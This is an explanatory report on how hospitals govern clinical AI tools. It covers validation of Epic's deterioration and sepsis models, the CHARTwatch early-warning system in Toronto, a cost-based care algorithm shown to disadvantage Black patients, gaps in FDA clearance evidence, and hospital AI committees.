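# Governance failures in healthcare AI: oversight, stakeholder involvement and human review

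## How a clinical AI tool reaches patients and who answers for it

Clinical AI is software that learns from data and informs or makes decisions about patients' care, documentation or coverage. Hospitals use it to estimate which inpatients are getting worse, to help read scans and to write up consultations. Insurers use it when deciding what to pay for. Governance is how an institution decides which of these tools to use, who answers for them, and when to change or stop them.

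*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimated that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025. It estimated that 77% used generative AI, which produces text such as visit notes, and 69% used predictive AI, which estimates risks. By then, 61% of hospitals had generative AI built into their electronic health records, up from the 31.5% that *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found for 2024.

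No single body answers for a clinical AI tool. A vendor or an in-house team builds it. A regulator, in the US the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), may review it before sale. A hospital committee approves it, a clinical department fits it into daily work, and a doctor or nurse at the bedside decides what to do about each output. Drugs and laboratory tests go through similar steps, but each step has long-established standards, accreditors and specialist staff. AI had no settled equivalent when Kim, Boag and colleagues interviewed 89 people, most of them at US health systems and their partner organisations, for *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2023). From the interviews they identified eight decision points, from choosing a problem to switching the tool off.

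### What the accuracy figures mean

A deterioration score turns a patient's vital signs, blood results and similar data into a number, updates it through the stay, and triggers an alert when the number passes a threshold. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, ran six such scores over 362,926 hospital stays at seven campuses of the Yale New Haven system. One of them was the Epic Deterioration Index, made by Epic, the leading US supplier of electronic health records. In 4.6% of stays the patient died on the ward or went from it to intensive care. With its threshold at 41, the Epic index flagged 33.5% of stays and caught 82% of the deteriorations. Scaled down to 100 patients and rounded to whole people, that gives:

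| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 30 | 34 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 65 | 66 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 4 of 5, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool leaves unflagged, here 65 of 95, or 68%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 4 of 34, or 12%. A nurse who answers every alert will therefore find one real deterioration for every eight or nine patients she checks.

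That PPV is low largely because deterioration is rare. On a ward where 20 patients in 100 deteriorated, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 16 true alerts and about 25 false ones, for a PPV of 39%. The results also depend on the unit of counting. When Edelson and colleagues counted single readings of the score, and credited only deteriorations within the next 24 hours, the same index at the same threshold had a sensitivity of 51% and a PPV of 6%. Raising the threshold to 54 reduced false alarms, with only 10.5% of stays flagged, but the index then caught just 54% of deteriorations and the median warning time fell from 31 hours to one.

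Vendors and researchers most often quote the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Epic index had an AUROC of 0.808. The National Early Warning Score, which needs no computer, had 0.829, and a machine-learning score called eCART had 0.895 (some of the study's authors work for AgileMD, which makes eCART). The AUROC doesn't depend on an alert threshold, so a hospital cannot use it alone to predict how many alerts to expect. The Epic index raised 30 false alarms in the table despite its respectable-sounding AUROC.

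### From a stated need to a launch

CHARTwatch, an early warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, is a good example of how a clinical AI tool reaches patients, because *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes the problems as well as the successes. The system was meant to identify sooner which patients on the hospital's general internal medicine ward would die or need intensive care. The ward has 78 beds and takes about 4,000 admissions a year.

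The choice of which problem to solve is not always made on clinical grounds. At some of the organisations that Kim and colleagues studied, frontline staff brought problems to their leaders, while at others the leaders chose. Vendors also pushed their products, and a clinical leader with a prior connection to a vendor could start a purchase without a thorough central evaluation. Departments with more money, such as radiology or cardiology, could get their problems solved before those of pediatrics. Interviewees also described many cases in which software with a few simple rules was a workable alternative to AI.

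The hospital then buys a model or builds its own. Building lets it see fully how the model was developed, but few hospitals outside the large research and teaching systems have the staff for it. Buying takes less work, but vendors have often lacked the documents a hospital needs to judge a product, or have been unwilling to share them. Many hospitals do both. Richwine and colleagues found that, among hospitals using predictive AI in 2025, 74% had models from their health-record supplier, 68% from other companies and 55% from their own staff.

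A buyer cannot assume that the regulator has checked a product. Edelson and colleagues reported that, as of October 2024, the FDA regarded AI early warning scores as medical devices but had cleared only two general ones. The Epic index, the most widely available, was not among them.

St. Michael's built its own tool, CHARTwatch, using admissions from 2011 to 2019. The developers had to choose a label, the recorded outcome a model learns to predict. They trained CHARTwatch to predict death on the ward or transfer to intensive care, a higher-acuity "step-up" unit or palliative care, then evaluated it mainly on death and intensive care transfer. They also had to set a threshold for alerts. Clinicians suggested two false alerts for each true one, and the team picked a cut-off that gave a PPV of 40% on past admissions. The threshold affects how often the tool interrupts ward staff, and a hospital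 that accepts a vendor's default setting leaves that decision to the vendor.

The next step is local validation, which means measuring the tool's performance on the adopting institution's own patients. A team that trains a model on its own hospital's records does much of this during development. For a purchased tool, someone has to decide to do it, and they should, because performance can vary even within one health system. In the Yale data, the Epic index had an AUROC of 0.856 at one campus and 0.727 at another.

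Archived records can't fully show how a tool will perform in use, so hospitals run a silent trial, in which the tool processes live data but its output is hidden from those giving care. St. Michael's began one in November 2019, planned to last four months, and extended it by six months when COVID-19 arrived. During the trial, the hospital switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a blood protein that signals heart damage, and the developers had to rescale that input. They also dropped medications and nursing notes from the model because of faulty database connections, with no loss of performance. When the hospital then moved patients and care teams around the building during the pandemic, the way the software identified the ward's patients had to be updated. PPV on data from this period was 31%, below the 40% target.

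How long a silent trial should run remains unsettled. Pou-Prom and colleagues asked for a framework to decide this, and a later review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, noted that healthcare still lacked formal guidance on silent evaluation.

Under guidance from the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), a hospital committee approves the validation plan, makes the final decision on clinical use and oversees safety monitoring afterwards. But interviewees told Kim and colleagues that, in practice, the people evaluating algorithms were typically business administrators who did not know enough about patient care, and that hospitals had no standard way of deciding whether to launch a tool or abandon it.

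CHARTwatch went live in August 2020 with two of the ward's seven medical teams. By 20 October it had reached all seven, along with the nurses and the palliative care team. Doctors and the charge nurse carry phones that receive high-risk alerts. Twice a day, the charge nurses also get a list of every patient's risk group, which they use to assign experienced nurses to the sickest patients. After an alert, staff are expected to follow a set response that includes checking vital signs every four hours. The bedside staff decide whether to act on an alert, and they may ignore a correct one or trust a false one. In the first months, staff met the vital-signs standard after about 65% of alerts in an average week. By early 2022, they met it after 74%.

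### After launch

A committee of doctors, nurses, an informatics specialist and the lead data scientist monitored CHARTwatch, weekly at first and later monthly. The committee tracked sensitivity, PPV, the number of alerts and the vital-signs measure, and it could also change how the tool worked. In March 2022, after complaints that a few patients were generating many alerts, the team silenced every alert after a patient's fifth.

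Even with this attention, the live figures are hard to interpret because they partly reflect how staff responded to the alerts. In the first 19 months, PPV was 27% on the broad outcome that the team had used to set the threshold, down from 31% in the silent period. On the narrower outcome of intensive care transfer or death, it rose from 17% to 26%. An alert that brings help in time to prevent the outcome can be counted as a false alarm, while one that prompts an early transfer to intensive care counts as a correct prediction.

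The University of Toronto's *AI tool reduces risk of unexpected hospital deaths by 26 per cent* reported a 26 per cent fall in unanticipated deaths on the ward after the hospital introduced CHARTwatch. The evaluation compared 13,649 general-medicine admissions, before and after launch, with 8,470 admissions to specialty units that had no alerts, according to the review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*. The comparison group makes this evidence stronger than a plain before-and-after count. But the study covered one hospital and was not randomised, and the general medicine ward also took most of the hospital's COVID-19 ward patients, so some of the difference may have other causes.

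Few hospitals seem to have had a committee like this one. Kim and colleagues found that no one was clearly responsible for the work that follows a launch, and that checks ranged from round-the-clock to once every three years. Staff turnover eroded training, and new tools crowded out old ones. The danger is drift, in which a tool's performance changes over time because patients, practice, equipment or data have changed.

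Retraining a model on recent data to correct drift can make it worse, because the model's use has altered those data. Suppose an alert brings a doctor to the bedside and the patient recovers. The record now shows alarming readings followed by no deterioration, and a model retrained on many such records will learn to treat alarming readings as safe. The Toronto team had not settled on a solution and was exploring substitute labels that would still count such patients as high-risk. With bought software, the vendor may issue the update, and the hospital has to decide whether to test it again before switching it on. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that every update have a recorded version, a responsible person's approval and a plan for reverting to the previous one, and that retraining be considered only after the root cause is found.

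Retirement is the stage people have the least experience with. Many of Kim and colleagues' interviewees had never updated or withdrawn a model. The rare exceptions included software for managing hospital capacity early in the pandemic, which its users dropped once they no longer found it useful, without anyone having to prove it harmful. Withdrawing a tool that people still rely on is harder, especially where no one is responsible for monitoring it and collecting the evidence to justify withdrawal.

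### Three meanings of "human in the loop"

People use this phrase for three different arrangements, and a hospital can have any one of them without the others.

Clinicians may test a tool before launch. Human-in-the-loop validation measures how well the tool and the people who will use it perform together. St. Michael's did something close to this when it compared CHARTwatch's predictions with more than 3,000 that clinicians made in real time. That comparison can show whether clinicians' predictions are more accurate than the model's, but not how well clinicians perform when they can see the model's output.

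In the strict sense, a human in the loop is a person who reviews each AI output before it takes effect and can reject it. CHARTwatch roughly fits this definition, since its alerts don't start treatment by themselves and doctors are supposed to weigh them against their own judgement. One hazard is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. Another is that reviewers see only the patients the tool flags. In the table of 100 patients, a reviewer could reject all 30 false alarms among the 34 flagged patients but would not see the patient the tool missed.

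The phrase can also mean staff who supervise the tool over months, as the Toronto committee did. CHARTwatch sent a median of two alerts a day across the whole ward, so a doctor who gets a handful in a week cannot tell whether one in three or one in six is real. Supervisors can tell from the totals, but usually too late to help the individual patient.

### When the model is wrong, and when nobody is placed to notice

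A technical failure is a fault in the model or its data, while a governance failure occurs when nobody is in a position to find the fault or act on it. The troponin change at St. Michael's was a technical problem that stayed small because developers, IT staff and clinicians were meeting every week while the tool was still silent. If the same change had come a year after launch, at a hospital that had bought its score and did not monitor it, the first wrong score would have been a technical failure. Repeated wrong scores would have been a governance failure, because nobody was checking for them.

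Governance can fail even when the tool works. An accurate model does no good if no one is responsible for responding to its alerts. If a department head buys a tool from a friendly vendor without any evaluation, it may work, but the hospital will have no way of knowing. Such failures are easy to miss because nothing may go wrong for a while.

*Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* offers a way to look for them in advance. It argues that at each stage a health system should specify the minimum evidence, the reviewer, the authority with power to act, and the decisions open to that authority: proceed, gather more data or validate further, restrict use or add safeguards, and pause or retire. Many of the organisations in the 2023 interviews had no reviewer for the period after launch, and more recent work gives little sign that the gap has closed. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond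 Model Development in Healthcare AI*, examined 25 reviews of the field and found that nearly everyone recommends monitoring, but mature evidence from tools in routine care remains sparse. The reviews draw on overlapping sources, so their agreement is weaker support than 25 independent reviews would be, but the overlap does not easily explain the shortage of evidence.

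## Tools adopted without checking what they predict or how well

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. About one in three people who die in US hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals have good reason to want software that detects it sooner. Epic released a sepsis model in 2018 in the health-record system many hospitals already used. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outside researchers had properly tested it.

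The first version was a logistic regression that added up weighted facts about a patient and converted the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters from three health organisations and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

### The Michigan validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of patients but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value was 12%.

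A tool that misses most cases could still be useful if it caught the ones that staff overlooked. Version 1 caught 843 cases at Michigan, but only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged 6,971 patients in all, so staff would have had to assess about 38 people for each one whose antibiotics were late.

Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold. Such a threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic also said that staff might have missed the 183 patients without the model.

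The threshold argument is weak. Michigan's operations committee had chosen 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed, and the AUROC would still have been 0.63. The point about the 183 patients is fairer, though whether finding them justifies nearly 7,000 alerts depends on how much staff time a hospital can spare.

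### Clinicians' suspicions in the label and the inputs

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap between Epic's figures and his team's to how Epic had labelled sepsis cases. Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports him saying that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which different hospitals and departments use differently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model trained on those labels learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Singh disagreed with Epic about what counts as sepsis and when it starts, but did not think Epic had miscalculated.

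A related problem was that version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor often orders antibiotics because she suspects an infection. If her order raises the score, the resulting alert gives her no new information. This is a form of label leakage, in which information about the answer gets into the data used to predict it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's apparent accuracy came from clinicians' suspicions of sepsis. Using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, they took each patient's highest score before a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. The strictest version counted only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria and before anyone had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, since these orders suggest that a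 clinician suspects sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that a sepsis model did no better than a coin toss on scores produced before clinicians had ordered a test or treatment, when it could still have told them something new. An evaluator who used every score could have called the model excellent. The distinction matters for most patients with sepsis, since in 85% of cases clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

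Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because any model has less information to use early in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no data on clinicians' orders. When they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first order, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of Epic's drop may therefore reflect how hard early sepsis is to predict. The researchers hypothesised that the use of antibiotics explained the rest, but they studied only one medical centre.

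The best evidence for version 1 is a randomised trial in one emergency department in late 2019. According to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, staff received the model's alerts for 285 patients, while the software recorded but silenced them for another 313. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner. Epic (2021) added that these patients had better outcomes with no increase in harmful treatment. This result is compatible with the Michigan findings, because an alert may prompt a doctor to act sooner even when she already suspects sepsis. But the trial was small, and Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

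### How Epic's other models compare

Michigan's experience was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gathered 22 studies, covering more than 2.3 million patients, in which researchers tested Epic's predictive models on hospitals' own patients. For the five models with more than one study, the pooled results compare with Epic's own figures as follows.

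| Epic model | Pooled AUROC | AUROC reported by Epic |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Epic's reported performance for the deterioration index was close to its measured performance, so a buyer can't assume that every vendor figure is inflated. For sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care, the gap between reported and measured performance was so large that chance is unlikely to explain it.

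The averages hide large differences between hospitals. Across nine hospitals in a single network, the sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. Malcom reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Hospitals might particularly want warnings for those patients.

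The sepsis average also rests on less evidence than its 922,754 patients suggest, because it combines only three studies, and two of them used Michigan records from overlapping periods. The true averages may be even lower if researchers are less likely to publish poor results.

### Version 2

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in late 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. Epic also changed the definition of sepsis that the model is trained to predict. The new definition, Sepsis-3, is an international consensus standard that requires both a suspected infection and worsening organ function. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, a company spokesperson said this definition did not exist when Epic developed the first model. Hospitals can now tune the model on their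 own records, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters (hospital stays or emergency visits).

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied version 2 of the model in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it first. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers found for each one the threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

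| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

Version 2 is clearly better than version 1, which kept running in the background at the same hospitals. On these patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and, at the same sensitivity, a PPV of 0.07 to 0.14.

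A threshold tuned for one health system may work badly in another. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. If Emory had copied Michigan's 14, it would have had many more false alarms. The researchers suspected that the model was better at finding sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital than sepsis that develops during a stay. That would help explain why the model did worse at the two systems that contributed only large specialist centres, where patients tend to be sicker and stay longer.

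#### What the Michigan figures mean for staff

In 1,000 encounters at Michigan, 41 patients would have sepsis, at a rate of 4.1%. The model would catch 60% of them, about 25, and miss 16. With a specificity of 0.83, it would also wrongly flag 17% of the 959 patients without sepsis, or 163 people.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 163 | 188 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 796 | 812 |
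| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

At Michigan, staff would assess 188 patients to find 25 with sepsis, a PPV of 13%. With MetroHealth's specificity of 0.96, the model would find the same 25 patients but raise only about 38 false alarms, and the PPV would be 40%.

Even the 60% figure is a favorable estimate, because it leaves out some sepsis cases. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count result is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no such result. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, or roughly 18 more for every 41 in the table. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of the hospital's cases.

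The table also counts patients rather than alerts. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can cross the threshold many times. Wong and colleagues also treated each score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. By that measure, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one, depending on the health system.

#### Does version 2 still follow the doctors?

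Version 2 depends much less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. For correctly flagged patients, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, again depending on the system.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, got a more mixed result at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in and around Boston. They ran a locally trained version 2 of the model silently on 198,494 encounters. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the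 first lactate test. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore still come from patients whom a doctor has already begun to investigate.

They also scored the same predictions against two other official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals' quality of care and 0.85 under the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. The number of patients with sepsis was 5,832 under Sepsis-3, 2,366 under the Medicare definition and 3,881 under the surveillance definition. A hospital that buys the model to improve its Medicare scores therefore needs to test it against a different definition than a hospital that wants to follow Sepsis-3.

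The new label still partly has the old problem, because researchers who apply Sepsis-3 to electronic records usually infer a suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics, as Wong and colleagues did. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated then counts as not having it. If the model flagged that patient, the evaluation would count the alert as a false alarm, although this is the most valuable kind of alert the model can give. The figures therefore leave out some clinicians' mistakes, and a hospital would need doctors to review patients' notes to find them.

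In the study at the four systems, the researchers collected their data after version 2 had gone live, so its alerts may have prompted the orders that they later used to identify sepsis. They found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates, which makes a large effect less likely. They did not test whether the model reduced deaths.

#### Who still uses version 1

Epic told Wong and colleagues that, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. By then, version 2 had been available for nearly three years, and the Michigan validation had been public for four. According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic had counted 125 organisations on version 1 and 78 on version 2 in May 2025, so hospitals seem to be switching. Tuning takes staff time and a large set of records, which may explain some of the delay. It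 is harder to see why a hospital would keep using the old model in the meantime without checking how it performs on its own patients.

Epic responded to the meta-analysis by saying that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. A spokesperson quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* said that the current sepsis model has built-in tuning to deal with differences between hospitals, and that Epic already advises customers to validate its models locally. This is a reasonable defence of version 2, but it does little for the organisations still on version 1, and the results from the four systems show that tuning leaves large differences. The advice to validate locally is sound, but it leaves the work to hospitals, many of which have adopted such tools without doing it.

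### Scoring stays or scoring predictions

A hospital that does test a model can still overestimate its performance, depending on how it counts successes. Suppose a patient's score crosses the alert threshold on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday, and sepsis begins on Thursday night. An evaluator who scores the whole stay would count one success. An evaluator who scores each prediction by whether sepsis follows within eight hours might count Thursday's alert as correct, but would count Monday's and Tuesday's as false alarms. The second method is probably closer to the experience of a nurse who answered all three alerts.

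Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated a sepsis model by hospital stay and by individual prediction on the same data. They ran version 2 of the model, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals, and clinicians didn't see the scores. The model had an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each true one when evaluated by stay, but an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each true one when evaluated by prediction.

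The gap comes partly from how evaluators choose the score that represents a stay. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which ignored any earlier false alarms. Nobody can choose that window in live care, because it requires knowing when sepsis will begin. For patients without sepsis, they used the highest score from the entire stay. The median stay was nearly seven days for patients with sepsis, but half of those without it left within five hours, which left little time for false alarms to accumulate.

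Scores calculated by prediction also depend on the evaluator's choices about how far ahead the model must predict and how to combine the results. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged the results. Dutta and colleagues, using a locally trained model, also looked eight hours ahead and got an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.89 when scored by stay. The gap at the Boston-area hospitals is therefore unusually wide. The lack of tuning and the method of averaging may both have contributed, but the published results don't show how much.

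The right scoring method depends on what the hospital will do with the alert. Scoring by stay is sensible if one alert puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, but if every alert calls a nurse to the bedside, the hospital needs the figure for individual predictions.

A hospital also needs to test the alerts as it plans to send them. Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for a few hours, which Wong and colleagues recommend to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They explained that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm first, and the silence then hides the alerts closer to onset. Silencing may still be worthwhile, since staff can stop responding if there are too many alerts, but it can suppress some of the warnings the hospital bought the model to provide.

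### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Evaluators of the sepsis model agreed on roughly what it was supposed to find. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a tool that performed well at predicting the wrong label.

US health systems and insurers used the tool to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so they are meant for the patients with the greatest need. The developers trained the tool to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Cost is a tempting stand-in for need, since sick people usually need more care and insurers already record every payment. By industry estimates, US organisations applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

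The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They also had the patients' diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs and insurance claims, so they could compare each score with later costs and health. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the patients would benefit.

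At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients' illnesses were more poorly controlled, so differences in who had received a diagnosis could not alone explain the gap.

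To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation covers one hospital and assumes that the number of chronic conditions is a good guide to who needs the programme. But the difference is large enough that a somewhat different measure of need would probably still show a serious problem.

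The algorithm did not use race as an input. The bias came from US health spending, which is lower for Black patients than for White patients with the same level of illness, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Across the study, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more. A model that predicts cost accurately will reproduce that difference.

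An ordinary accuracy check would therefore have missed the problem, because it compares the predictions with the label, here cost, which the algorithm predicted well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so even checking accuracy separately by race would have revealed little wrong. The problem appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with illness, which the developers had not designed the algorithm to predict. Local validation would have missed it too if it only repeated the vendor's test on the hospital's own patients.

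Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which reproduced their analysis on its own national data from about 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then made a fairly simple fix. They kept the data and training method but changed the label from cost to an index that combined predictions of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

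Choosing the label therefore meant deciding who should get extra care, though it could look like a technical detail. Before running any statistics, a hospital can ask a vendor what outcome its model predicts. If the model predicts cost and the hospital wants to find the sickest patients, the hospital knows it has to check how cost differs from sickness.

### What FDA clearance establishes

Hospitals can't assume that the regulator has done this checking for them. In the US, most AI medical devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The manufacturer generally doesn't have to show in a clinical trial that patients do better, and the earlier product may never have had such a trial either.

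Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for evidence on every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a study whose main outcome matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness, hospital admission or ability to carry out daily activities. Most of the other studies measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect outcome. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the registered trials.

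First, the researchers ran an automated search of PubMed, a database of medical papers, for the names of devices and manufacturers together with terms such as "mortality" and "readmission". Second, they used software to extract trial registration numbers from the FDA's summaries of cleared devices, then checked the trials by hand. Third, they searched PubMed for papers that mentioned those numbers.

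This method will miss some evidence. The first step can miss a paper that uses a different name for a product. The second depends on the FDA's summary containing a trial number, and the researchers couldn't open all of the summaries. A trial that began after clearance is unlikely to appear there. They also did not systematically search for unregistered studies and had no access to tests that manufacturers had kept private. The true number is therefore probably higher than the three they found, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that most cleared devices have no public evidence of better patient outcomes.

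Manufacturers' reports to the FDA show a similar shortage. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that only six of 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023 had a randomised trial, and that nearly half of the 691 had no reported study design. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of orthopaedic devices had reached the market with no reported clinical testing, while 68.6% relied on retrospective analysis of patient data.

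This doesn't mean that the devices are harmful or inaccurate. Some may need less evidence than others, since software that sharpens an image poses a different risk from software that decides which patients a doctor sees first. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort the devices by risk or compare them with medical devices that don't use AI, so their count can't show whether AI is worse than the rest of the industry. They also note that the FDA has non-public ways of monitoring devices. A hospital deciding whether to buy a device cannot see that information, and clearance alone gives it no estimate of how the device will perform on its own patients.

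## Weak oversight inside hospitals

Hospitals have to find out for themselves how an AI tool performs on their own patients, and many in the US now give this job to an AI committee. *AI Governance in Health Systems* (Parker, Economou and Silcox, 2024) describes how these committees work, drawing mainly on a working group from six US health systems. The group included people from Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Kaiser Permanente, which have far more money and technical staff than most hospitals. Many of its members worked on AI at those systems, so the paper is better evidence of how hospitals design committees than of how well the committees perform.

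### How an AI committee should work

A committee can review only the tools it knows about. Some health systems tell staff when and how to submit a tool, and rely on their IT and purchasing departments to catch any that staff don't submit. The committee keeps an inventory, and at some systems it also adds tools that were in use before the committee existed. A hospital with no inventory would have struggled to answer California's attorney general, who in 2022 began asking hospital chief executives for a list of their commercial decision-making tools and contact details for whoever was responsible for checking whether the tools affected some groups differently from others.

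Next, the committee decides how much scrutiny each tool needs. It might only register billing software but closely examine a tool that directly affects patient care. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) describes one scheme with levels ranging from a full committee evaluation to no further review. Sorting tools this way saves time, but a committee can assign a tool to the wrong level. The algorithm that predicted patients' costs might have looked like financial software, although hospitals used it to decide who got extra care.

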